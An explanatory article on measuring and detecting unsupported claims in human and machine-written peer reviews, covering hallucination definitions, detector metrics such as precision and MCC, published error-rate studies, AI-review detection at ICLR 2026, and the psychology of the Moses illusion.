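# Detecting unsupported content in machine-written text that readers cannot check, with peer review as the main case

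## What is unsupported content, and when can a reader not check it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a fluent summary or critique of almost any document. Some of what they write has no basis in the document. A summary may name a dataset the researchers never used, or a critique may object to an experiment nobody ran. Researchers call this hallucination and have studied it mostly in tasks where one text has to stay close to another, such as summarization, translation and answering questions about a passage.

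Peer review is a task of the same kind. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers report on its merits, and an editor or committee decides largely on the basis of their reports. Some reviewers now draft these reports with language models. The artificial intelligence conference AAAI piloted language models for initial reviews in its 2026 cycle, according to *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a hallucination-detection test set built from conference reviews.

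The word "hallucination" has no agreed meaning. In early work on text generation, it meant content unfaithful to a given source. As general-purpose models spread, researchers extended it to false statements about the world, and then to output that conflicts with instructions or logic. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The paper proposes restricting the term to wrong answers that express no doubt. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) also excludes statements with qualifying language, but it counts unverified statements as well as false ones, and it leaves the judgment to a human expert able to make it.

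The oldest sense of "hallucination" is the most useful for peer review, because there is a fixed text to check against. Lin and colleagues use a version of it in which a review claim is hallucinated if the submitted paper does not support it or shows it to be wrong. A hallucination in this sense is an unsupported claim, and the source document is the text that should support it, which in peer review is the submitted paper.

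### Backed, true, or machine-written

Whether a source document supports a claim, whether the claim is true, and whether a machine wrote it are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. The usual terms are faithfulness, for agreement with a given document, and factuality, for agreement with the world. An accurate summary of a paper with a botched experiment will repeat the botched result, so the paper supports every sentence of the summary even though some are false. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), gives an example of the opposite sort, in which a model is asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, names the right author, and adds that the manuscript was complete in 1797. The reference text does not contain that date. The addition may well be accurate, but a reader with only the reference text cannot tell.

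Who wrote a passage is a separate question from whether its claims are supported. A human reviewer can misread a table that a language model reports correctly. Software that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage therefore doesn't show an editor whether any particular claim in it is supported.

Readers who confuse faithfulness with factuality can easily misread the hallucination rates that accompany new models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI systems, takes its rates from a test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The firm calculates the rate by dividing wrong answers by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals, so the rate measures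 how often a model guesses when it does not know.

This rate varies widely between current models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate also changes sharply between releases from one company. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

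The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly, and its rate of 11% applies to the remaining 42%, which gives fewer than five wrong answers per hundred questions. A model that knows more can still guess when it doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions. That is more than half of the about 21 questions it fails to get right.

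These are measurements of recall, and they do not carry over to reviews, because a model that writes a review normally has the paper in its input. How often a model guesses at trivia may not predict whether it will summarize the paper reliably or misreport one of its tables. Measuring faithfulness requires comparing the output with the document.

### Contradiction and silence

A claim lacks support if the source document contradicts it or doesn't settle it either way. Alansari and Luqman use the standard labels, intrinsic hallucination for the first case and extrinsic hallucination for the second. In their example, the date of 1797 is an extrinsic hallucination, while naming Charles Dickens as the author would have been an intrinsic one. Researchers often sort claims automatically with an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one passage supports another, contradicts it or leaves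 it open. They also use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess a text or a claim.

Both kinds of failure are usually faults in a summary. Neither is automatically a fault in a review, because a reviewer's job includes disagreeing with the paper and raising things the authors left out. If the authors state that their proof is complete and a reviewer objects that the third step fails, the objection contradicts the paper but may be the most valuable sentence in the review. However, a reviewer may not misreport the paper's contents, for instance by objecting to a third step that the proof does not contain.

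When a paper does not mention something a reviewer discusses, whether the reviewer's claim is unsupported depends on what it says. Suppose a reviewer complains that the paper's comparison with a rival method is unfair. If the paper has no such comparison, the complaint is unsupported because it attributes to the paper something that is not there. If another reviewer complains that the paper lacks this comparison, the absence makes the complaint correct, and a single comparison in an appendix would make it false. Confirming that complaint means searching the whole paper, which takes much more work than finding one passage. A third reviewer might write that another group published the same method two years ago. That claim has to be checked against the published literature, and the paper's failure to mention the group may be the reviewer's whole point. The remark that the contribution is modest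 is an opinion, which no passage could verify. Lin and colleagues keep such judgments separate from checkable claims.

A checker that treats every claim not found in the paper as a fabrication will flag fair criticism along with invented claims. A sensible first step is to ask whether a sentence attributes something to the paper, says the paper lacks something, or brings in an outside fact.

### One sentence, five ways to spoil it

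This example and its names are invented. A paper reports testing a program called Kestrel on only one task, named-entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organizations in text. The test uses one collection of news articles, HarborNews. The first row of the table reports this correctly, and each later row spoils it in a different way.

| Version | Sentence in the review | What the paper contains |
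|---|---|---|
| Original | The authors test Kestrel on named-entity recognition with the HarborNews dataset. | The same |
| Irrelevant | Sourdough needs a long second rise in a cool room. | Nothing on the subject |
| Negated | The authors do not test Kestrel on named-entity recognition with the HarborNews dataset. | The opposite |
| Name-swapped | The authors test Kestrel on named-entity recognition with the CivicWire dataset. | No dataset of that name |
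| Task-swapped | The authors test Kestrel on relation extraction with the HarborNews dataset. | No test on that task |
| Invented terminology | The authors test Kestrel on named-entity recognition with the HarborNews dataset, using span-lattice calibration. | No such technique |

Anyone can reject the sourdough sentence without opening the paper, because it is off topic. The negated sentence is harder to reject, although the rest of the review may contradict it, for example if the next paragraph discusses the HarborNews results. The last three versions are plausible fabrications that fit the topic and read naturally, so a reader needs the paper to see that the details are wrong. Relation extraction, the task of working out how the named people and places are connected, is a real task that such a program might well perform. "Span-lattice calibration" sounds like a technique, but no such technique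 exists.

The example also shows why careful checking starts with the separate claims inside a sentence. The original sentence makes at least three atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately: that the authors tested Kestrel, that the task was named-entity recognition, and that the data came from HarborNews. The name-swapped version gets two of them right. A checker that scores the whole sentence by its overall similarity to the paper will find a close match and can miss the wrong name.

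Errors that researchers deliberately add to sentences in this way are called planted errors. They are useful because the researchers know exactly what a detector should find.

### Who reads a review, and what they can check

To check a claim against a paper, a reader needs the paper, enough expertise to understand it, and time. The authors have the paper and the expertise. They know what they tested, so they will notice a false dataset name. But they have a stake in the outcome, and they can object only after the review has been sent. A journal editor has the paper too, but often handles submissions on subjects far from their own, which is why editors ask for reviewers. Someone who receives only the review, or a decision letter that quotes it, cannot check its claims against the paper.

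Asking a model to show where a claim came from does not necessarily let a reader check it. Norman and colleagues describe chatbots that gave voters wrong dates for early voting. When the instructions required the path from an official government site to the page with the date, the output listed a series of pages that did not exist.

Time is scarce at conferences. According to Lin and colleagues, submissions to major conferences on language processing rose from about 3,400 in 2020 to more than 8,000 in 2025. Most of the added work falls on area chairs, researchers who each oversee a batch of papers and their reviews. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, aims for three reviews per paper. The area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection and writes a meta-review, which summarizes the reviews and the discussion that followed. Senior area chairs oversee the area chairs. Under ICLR's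 2026 guide, their duties include keeping standards even across area chairs, deciding borderline papers, and consulting the program chairs, who run the whole selection, on the hardest ones. The *Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* for AISTATS, another machine learning conference, require them to discuss every proposed decision with the program chairs.

Official guidance for area chairs calls for some reading of the paper but does not require a line-by-line check. CCN, a conference on computational neuroscience, tells its area chairs to "become familiar with the contents" of their submissions. In 2021, ICLR recommended that chairs describe the paper in the meta-review using both their own reading and the reviewers' characterization of it. A chair who follows that advice can repeat a reviewer's false claim in good faith, and the claim then carries the chair's authority as well as the reviewer's.

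A change at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, makes that first reading more important. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) announces a pilot in which area chairs write a short meta-review before the authors respond. In the most common case, the chair lists the critical concerns from the reviews, and the authors need not address anything else. One of the organizers' examples of a critical concern is "an important missing baseline", meaning an existing method that the paper should have used as a comparison. A false report of a missing baseline is also Lin and colleagues' first example of a hallucinated claim. If the chair lists such a claim, the authors have to spend part of their response refuting it. Nobody has to address a real problem that the chair leaves off the list. When a paper is heading for rejection, the chair should also ask the authors whether the concerns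 rest on a gross misinterpretation. This safeguard relies on the authors to detect the error, and it is better suited to a misunderstanding of the whole paper than to one wrong name in a long review.

Fluent prose makes unsupported content harder to detect. Norman and colleagues argue that readers attribute expertise to well-formed text, and Kim and colleagues point out that a confidently stated error gives the reader no cue to check it. Software could supply that cue in two ways. A grounded check compares each claim with the source document. A reference-free check uses only the text itself or the model's behavior, such as whether its repeated answers to the same question agree.

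### How to score a detector

Suppose, again as an invented example, that a detector examines 1,000 claims from reviews, of which 50 are unsupported and 950 are sound.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 10 |
| Sound claims | 95 | 855 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the detector finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound claims that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here only 40 of 135, or 30%, which is much worse than the other two figures might suggest. An editor who followed up every flag would waste effort on more than two-thirds of them.

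Plain accuracy hides this. The detector is right about 895 of the 1,000 claims, or 89.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 95%. Researchers therefore prefer measures that combine the counts differently. One is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), which is 0.43 here. F1 does not count the 855 sound claims that the detector correctly left unflagged, so it can give a useless detector a misleadingly high score. On a test set where half of the claims are unsupported, flagging every claim yields an F1 of 0.67.

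The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts. Multiply the two counts of correct decisions, subtract the product of the two counts of mistakes, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

MCC = (40 × 855 − 95 × 10) / √(50 × 950 × 135 × 865) ≈ 0.45

MCC ranges from −1 to 1. Perfect detection gives 1, and random flagging gives a value near 0. Flagging everything makes the formula zero divided by zero, which is set to 0 by convention. Lin and colleagues report MCC alongside the other measures because their data contains unequal numbers of hallucinated and sound items.

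Precision also depends on what share of the claims are unsupported, which affects how to read almost any published result. If the same detector checks 500 unsupported claims and 500 sound ones, with recall still at 80% and the false-positive rate still at 10%, it raises 400 correct flags and 50 false ones. Its precision rises from 30% to 89%, although the detector hasn't changed. A test set full of planted errors can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be to an area chair, whose reviews may contain very few unsupported claims.

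## How often do peer reviews contain unsupported claims, and do machines make more of them than people?

Published estimates differ widely. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, found factual errors in 2.5% of review comments on natural-science papers. *PeerCheck*, a 2026 paper on improving machine-written reviews, gives a rate of about one claim in five for reviews from a plainly prompted language model. Both figures may be right, because the researchers counted different things. Anyone running a detector still needs to know which rate is closer to that of the reviews they are checking, because precision depends heavily on how common the errors are.

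### Misinformed points in human reviews

Human reviewers made these errors before language models could write a review. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) studied reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. Even the latest of those reviews were due before ChatGPT's release, according to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of how similar reviews have become.

Ryu and colleagues divided each review into points. They called a question "misinformed" if the paper already answers it, and a weakness "misinformed" if it is incorrect or rests on an incorrect premise about the paper. A question can imply a false claim without stating one. For example, a reviewer who asks how long training took, when the paper gives the time in a table, implies that the paper leaves it out.

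Premises matter because many of the weaknesses reviewers list are short arguments with unstated steps. Suppose a reviewer writes that a method may fail on other languages because the paper uses only English data. The argument needs a premise about the data, which can be checked against the paper, and another about how much languages differ, which probably can't. To make such steps explicit, Ryu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each argument as a list of premises and a conclusion. A logic solver then tested whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and the model checked that the rewrite was faithful to the original.

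Fifteen graduate students in AI spent 244 hours rating the resulting 657 points: 143 questions, 92 claims without reasons, and 422 arguments. Three students independently scored each point on a five-point scale, then reviewed those on which their scores differed widely. A premise with a score of 1 or 2 counted as false, and under the strictest scoring rule, one false premise made an argument misinformed.

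By this standard, 15.2% of weaknesses and 26.4% of questions were misinformed, or about 18% of all points. The labels are not very reliable. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.489 for the median group of students and 0.663 for the best group. The students chose the 40 papers to suit their own interests, so the papers are not a random sample of ICLR submissions.

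Ryu and colleagues then asked eight language models to score the same points. The models' agreement with the students was an F1 of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, with GPT-5 highest at 0.48. If 18% of points are misinformed, a program that flagged every point would score about 0.30, so the models did only modestly better than that. They did best on questions (0.48 to 0.58) and worst on bare claims, where no model exceeded 0.24 and two scored zero. Many of those claims were value judgments with no stated reason, and it is hard to say what would make them false.

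Models did much better when they judged an argument's premises instead of the whole argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.47. The models received the main text and tables but no figures or appendices, so they couldn't tell when an appendix contained an experiment that a reviewer called missing. All eight models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

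### A narrower definition gives a lower rate

Misinformed points are a broader category than unsupported claims, because the false premise can be about the wider field as well as the paper. Song and colleagues used a single, narrower definition to relabel three collections of review comments that experts had already judged, including Ryu and colleagues'. They counted a comment as containing a factual error if it made a claim about the paper that the paper does not support. They did not count mistakes of judgment, such as exaggerating a small concern.

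The relabeled set has 9,267 comments on 217 papers. Factual errors appear in 4.8% of the comments on language-processing papers and 2.5% of those on natural-science papers. The machine learning comments, which come from Ryu and colleagues, have a higher share of errors. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection, because that part of the set includes only arguments and leaves out bare claims and questions.

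In the language-processing reviews, nearly all the errors are misreadings of the paper or complaints that it lacks something it contains. Claims with no basis in the paper, which would include invented datasets or techniques, are rare. People wrote most of these comments, so the pattern mainly describes human error.

The natural-science figure depends heavily on whether errors of judgment are counted along with errors of fact. In Song and colleagues' study, experts explained in writing why they considered 178 comments incorrect. GPT-5.5 sorted these explanations into 65 factual errors, 92 errors of judgment and 21 unclear cases. Two of the researchers repeated the sorting without seeing the model's labels and largely agreed with it. Counting every comment the experts rejected would therefore have given a total almost three times the number of factual errors.

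### Comparing people with machines

In the most direct comparison on the same papers, machine-written reviews contained fewer hallucinated claims than human ones. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Sem-Detect* while building software to tell who wrote a review, because they suspected that factual errors might help identify machine-written reviews. They sampled 30 papers from ICLR 2021 and compared the human reviews with reviews they had generated using two Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. The human reviews averaged 0.32 hallucinated claims each, while the models' averages ranged from 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.17 for Qwen3-235B.

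To get these numbers, Duarte and colleagues first had a language model split every review into single claims. A small classifier then discarded about a quarter of the claims because they could not be checked against a paper, such as praise for clear writing. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, assessed the remaining claims one at a time. It was given the full paper and the full review, and told to be "extremely conservative". Invented methods, datasets and names counted as hallucinations. A wrong number also counted if it was critical to the method or experiments and the paper stated a different one. Errors that might have come from misunderstanding or faulty reasoning did not count.

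In this collection, the human reviews of ICLR 2021 papers contain more unsupported claims than the machine-written ones, even though they contain fewer claims overall (an average of 23, compared with 32). The gap is wider when measured per claim, with a rate of about 1.4% for humans and between 0.1% and 0.5% for the models.

One of the better reasons for caution is the small number of errors. The collection has about four human reviews per paper, so 30 papers would supply about 120 human reviews and fewer than 40 hallucinated claims. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the total would be a handful at most.

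A second problem is that the checker is a language model, and nobody knows how many unsupported claims it missed. Duarte and colleagues inspected its judgments by hand and found them largely accurate, but they don't report its recall. Measuring recall would mean checking the claims that passed against the papers, or planting errors and counting how many the checker caught. Recall matters most for plausible fabrications, such as a dataset that would have suited the paper, because the checker has to detect that the name appears nowhere in a long document. If machines make this kind of error more often than people do, the check would make machine reviews look more reliable than they are.

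The instructions also allow misunderstandings to pass, and these are among the most common factual errors in Song and colleagues' data, so the check doesn't show whether people or machines misread papers more often. It also doesn't cover the quarter of claims that the classifier discarded, some of which may have been checkable.

Duarte and colleagues suggest that the models made fewer errors because they engaged with the papers superficially and said less that was specific. That may be true of some models, but at least one often refers to specific parts of a paper, even if some of those references could be wrong. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports how often reviews of ICLR papers refer to a numbered figure, table, section or equation. Reviews by a Llama model almost never did, and human reviews averaged about one such reference in all. Reviews by a GPT model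 averaged around 30 references to figures, 35 to tables and 42 to sections.

Experts who judged newer models found more errors in machine reviews than in the best human ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The machine reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the manuscript, supplementary files and code, search the web, and make up to five criticisms per paper. The scientists counted a criticism as correct if its main point was right and clearly stated.

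| Reviewer | Correct criticisms |
|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% |

The two human rows are extremes because the scientists picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper after rating the individual criticisms, and correctness presumably influenced the choice. A typical human reviewer probably falls between the two, as the three models do. The ratings are also noisy. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, which is larger than the gap of six to ten points between the models and the best humans.

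Kim, Yoon and colleagues traced most of the models' incorrect criticisms to a poor grasp of a subfield's conventions, overweighting minor issues, and a tendency to lose track of content across long papers and supplementary files. The last is the most likely to produce unsupported claims, since a model that has lost track of an appendix may report its contents as missing.

Song and colleagues' relabeled comments can be used to compare factual errors alone. In the language-processing reviews, people made 278 errors in 6,061 comments (4.6%) and models made 30 in 405 (7.4%). The machine counts are small, and those reviews date from 2024 or earlier. The natural-science comments come from Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, so the models are more recent. Those models made 25 of the 65 factual errors and had written roughly a third of the criticisms in the study, so their error rate was close to the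 human one.

These comparisons support neither the common assumption that machine-written reviews are much less faithful to the paper than human ones nor the conclusion that they are more faithful. In all of them, the models had the paper in their input, and a reviewer who pastes in only an abstract could get much worse results.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest test under real conditions took place at AAAI's 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labeled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Generating them all took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

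GPT-5 wrote the reviews in stages. It received each paper as both a PDF and plain text, because it had misread equations and tables in early trials with the PDF alone. It then examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, using a code interpreter to check calculations and a search tool to find related work. It drafted a review from its notes, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, factual problems and incomplete citations, and then wrote the final version.

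A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, screened the finished reviews, and the organizers read every review it flagged. This check was reference-free, meaning that o4-mini did not have the paper. It could look for offensive language, signs of bias, revealed identities or missing sections, but it could not catch a false statement about an experiment. The only grounded check was the self-critique, in which GPT-5 examined its own work. Biswas and colleagues do not report how many unsupported claims the self-critique removed or how many remained.

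The researchers did check the 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen reviews. GPTZero, a commercial detection service, matched 1,346 to published work, marked eight as uncertain and labeled two as fake. The researchers looked up these ten by hand and found that the eight uncertain ones were real. One of the two labeled fake was a real technical manual, and the other gave the right authors and title but the wrong venue. Only one citation in 1,356 was therefore faulty, which counts against the idea that machine-written reviews inevitably contain invented references. However, the check established only that the cited works exist, not that the reviews described them or the submissions accurately.

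The main evidence on the quality of the reviews themselves is a survey with 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and the senior members who oversee them. In each response, the respondent rated one review on a series of statements, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, on identifying technical errors in the paper. But respondents also thought AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own, by 0.22 points, and slightly more likely to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions, by 0.11. These results are compatible, because a reviewer who raises more technical points has more chances both to find errors and to make them. In the written comments, "factual errors and misreadings" was among the five most common complaints about the pilot.

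These are impressions from people who chose to respond, and the mix of respondents differed between human and AI reviews. Authors supplied 2,500 of the 3,825 responses about human reviews but only 575 of the 2,009 about AI reviews. Most of the rest came from people reviewing for the conference. The overall differences therefore partly reflect who answered. Authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did, but they were comparing human reviews that could get their paper rejected with AI reviews that carried no score.

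Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers in which they had planted errors. Across 783 altered papers, the full system's reviews identified the error 64% of the time, compared with 43% for a single prompt. This test measures what a review overlooks, not how much of its content is unsupported.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree about the unit to count, about what makes a statement an error, and about who decides.

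| Study | Unit | Rate | What counts as an error | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu and colleagues | Review point | 15.2% of weaknesses, 26.4% of questions | A false premise, or a question the paper answers | Graduate students |
| Song and colleagues, language processing | Comment | 4.6% human, 7.4% machine | A statement about the paper that it does not support | Researchers in the field |
| Song and colleagues, natural science | Comment | 2.5% | The same | Scientists, then GPT-5.5 |
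| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | Criticism | 8% to 21% human, 14% to 18% machine | A wrong or unclear main point | Scientists |
| Duarte and colleagues | Review | 0.32 per human review, 0.03 to 0.17 per machine review | A clear fabrication or false statement | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| *PeerCheck* (2026) | Claim | 21% machine | No support under a fixed retrieval procedure | Fixed labeling procedure |

The same reviews can have error rates that differ several-fold, depending on what is counted. Ryu and colleagues' 422 arguments contain 1,748 rated premises, about four each. If 4% of premises were false and the errors fell at random, about 15% of arguments would contain at least one false premise. Duarte and colleagues' result for people can likewise be reported as 1.4% of claims, 0.32 hallucinations per review, or, if the errors are spread at random, a little over a quarter of reviews with at least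 one hallucination.

The rates also differ because the studies define unsupported claims differently. Duarte and colleagues do not count misunderstandings, Song and colleagues do, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues also count errors of judgment. *PeerCheck* has the highest rate for machine-written reviews, based on ten claims from each review of 40 papers. A further 31% of those claims were not verifiable, and adding them to the unsupported claims could wrongly suggest that half of what the model wrote was unfounded. A procedure that retrieves passages before labeling a claim can also mark a sound claim as unsupported because it retrieved the wrong passage. The unsupported share fell from 21% to about 12% when the reviews were written with more elaborate prompts.

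The count also depends on the judge. An LLM judge told to pass doubtful cases will produce a low count, and experts often disagree with each other. No study has had several kinds of judge assess the same reviews under several definitions, so we can't tell how much each factor affects the count.

Song and colleagues' range of roughly 2.5% to 5% is the best available estimate of how often a review comment misstates the paper. It starts from expert judgments, covers several thousand comments and uses the relevant definition. If 5% of comments misstate the paper, the hypothetical detector described earlier has a precision of 30%. At 2.5%, its precision drops to 17%, so an editor would follow up about five false alarms for every real error.

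### How many ICLR 2026 reviews did machines write?

The best available estimate of the share of ICLR reviews that are fully AI-generated is 21%. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that software from Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection, classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated. The software detected at least some AI involvement, including light editing, in more than half of all reviews. ICLR's own retrospective counts 76,139 reviews, which fits the percentage. The conference's 2026 policy requires reviewers to disclose their use of language models and forbids false claims, whether a person or a model drafted the text.

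False alarms on purely human writing are unlikely to explain much of this total. When Pangram ran the same software on ICLR reviews from 2022, it classified none as fully AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) provides some outside support. It found 58 accusations in authors' comments at ICLR 2026 that a particular review was machine-written. Pangram had labeled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated and only two fully human. However, authors tend to complain about blatant cases, which are also the easiest for software to detect.

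It is harder to distinguish reviews written by a machine from those written by a person and polished by a machine. Reviews from 2022 don't help with this, because almost nobody was polishing them with a language model then. Duarte and colleagues ran their own detector on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers and classified 5% as fully machine-written and 61% as polished, compared with 24% and 32% from Pangram's software. Their 5% is probably too low, because in their tests the detector found 91% of machine-written reviews from familiar models, but only about 65% when the models and prompts were new to it.

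Other detectors' results differ just as much. *Twice-Told Critiques* compared two detectors on 415,248 reviews from 2023 onward. MELD flagged 37% and GigaCheck 14%, with 12% flagged by both. MELD also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a language model had only polished, which suggests that such reviews make up much of the difference. ICLR also ran two detectors, called their accuracy "far from perfect", and alerted area chairs only when both judged a review to be entirely machine-generated. Its retrospective does not give the share of reviews that both judged this way.

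If 21% is roughly right, fully machine-written reviews would account for between 2% and 12% of the hallucinated claims at such a conference, based on Duarte and colleagues' rates. Based on Song and colleagues' rates for language processing, and assuming every review has the same number of comments, they would account for about 30% of the factual errors. The rest would come from reviews that people wrote or helped write. On either set of figures, a conference that checked only the reviews its software had identified as machine-written would miss most of the errors.

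## Why do people miss a plausible false name when they notice an absurd one?

Psychologists have known since 1981 that people often accept a sentence with a wrong name in it even when they know the right one, especially if the two names have a lot in common. Even readers who know the subject may therefore miss false claims in a review, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Moses and the Ark

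The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although in the Bible it was Noah who took the animals. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. They use "semantic illusion" for the wider tendency to overlook a wrong word that fits the context.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarizes the first experiments, which Erickson and Mattson ran. Participants answered 52.3% of the trick questions as if nothing were wrong, even though they knew the facts and had been warned that some questions might be unanswerable. When they instead judged statements as true or false, with the wrong name at the start of the sentence, the rate fell to 26.5%. Replacing Moses with Nixon made the illusion disappear.

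One possible explanation is that people notice the mistake but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant to ask. To test this, Speckmann and Unkelbach added a multiple-choice option stating that the question could not be answered in its current form. Their 200 online participants still gave the trick answer more than half the time.

Carelessness could also explain the errors, so the researchers offered students money. In the best-paid group, students gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, up to a possible €12. They fell for about 8.1 of 20 trick questions, compared with 9.6 among students who were not playing for money. Payment reduced errors by only about a sixth.

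People also read the wrong word rather than skipping it. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, describe earlier experiments that timed readers word by word. If anything, readers spent longer on the wrong name when they missed it than when they caught it. Studying the correct facts beforehand helped them answer ordinary questions but did not help them spot the false names.

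### Strong and weak impostors

Researchers call a wrong word a strong impostor if it is close in meaning to the right one, and a weak impostor if it is more distant. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about Snoopy, the black and white dog in a famous comic strip. In that question, "cat" would be a strong impostor for "dog" and "mouse" a weak one.

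The example comes from questions that Hannon and Daneman used in 2001. Their participants caught 53% to 56% of strong impostors and 64% to 68% of weak ones, according to *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis that tabulates two decades of such experiments (Büttner, 2002). In a Dutch experiment from 1990, participants missed 29% of closely related names and 16% of less related ones. The difference is consistent but fairly small, and people miss many weak impostors too. Nearly everyone notices a false name only when it is as unrelated to the topic as Nixon is to the Ark.

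A wrong name is even harder to catch when it sounds like the right one. In an experiment by Shafto and MacKay, listed in Büttner's table, listeners responded correctly to 91% of questions when the wrong name was unrelated to the right one, 70% when it was related in meaning, and 51% when it was related in both meaning and sound. Shafto and MacKay did not check what the listeners knew, so ignorance may explain some of the errors. Still, the result suggests that if a paper uses a dataset called HarborNews, readers would miss "HarborTimes" more often than "CivicWire".

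Whether people notice an error also depends on the rest of the sentence. Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of a plane crash. Burial fits so well with a plane crash that in one version only 26% objected. When the same question was about a bicycle crash, 80% did. In another version, which asked about "the surviving dead", only 23% noticed the problem, although people need no outside knowledge to see that the phrase contradicts itself. A reader may therefore also miss a negated claim in a review, even if the next paragraph contradicts it.

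Most of these experiments used single sentences. Baker and Wagner asked people to underline false information in short explanatory paragraphs, which is closer to reading a review. Readers found 80% of the errors in main clauses but only 69% of those in subordinate clauses. Reviews often mention datasets and methods in passing, in subordinate clauses such as "while the results on CivicWire are encouraging". Baker and Wagner's readers were also looking for errors, whereas an area chair is usually reading for the reviewer's opinion.

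### Partial matching

Kamas and colleagues explain the illusion by partial matching. As people read a question, they compare its words with what they remember and accept a word if it overlaps enough with the memory. Moses and Noah are both old, bearded biblical characters associated with stories about water, so readers often accept "Moses". They notice "Nixon" because he has no obvious connection with the Ark.

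This tolerance is useful because people rarely meet a fact again in exactly the words in which they learned it. A reader who required an exact match would fail to recognize most of what they know. But the same tolerance makes readers miss a wrong word that has enough of the right associations.

The theory also helps explain why machine-written errors could be hard to spot. A language model produces words that are likely in their context, so its mistakes will tend to be strong impostors. For example, a dataset it invents for a paper on news articles will probably sound like a news dataset.

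Kamas and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to catch more false names. A reader can do this by getting better at telling false names from true ones, or by becoming more willing to call any name false. The second approach also raises the false-positive rate.

Most of the changes tested made students more suspicious of normal questions. Students who only had to label each question as normal or distorted missed 38% of the distorted ones, about the same as the 37% missed by students who also had to answer the questions. But they wrongly rejected 11% of the normal ones, compared with 5%. Printing the critical name in capital letters cut the misses from 34% to 25%. This made students somewhat better at telling the questions apart, but also more suspicious of normal ones.

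Only one method helped without making people noticeably more suspicious. Before the trick question, the researchers asked about something that distinguishes the true name from the false one, such as which sea Moses parted. People then missed the false name 30% of the time, compared with 42% after an unrelated question. This suggests that a general warning to watch for errors in reviews would mostly make readers doubt everything more. Reminding them what is distinctive about the paper's dataset or task would probably help more.

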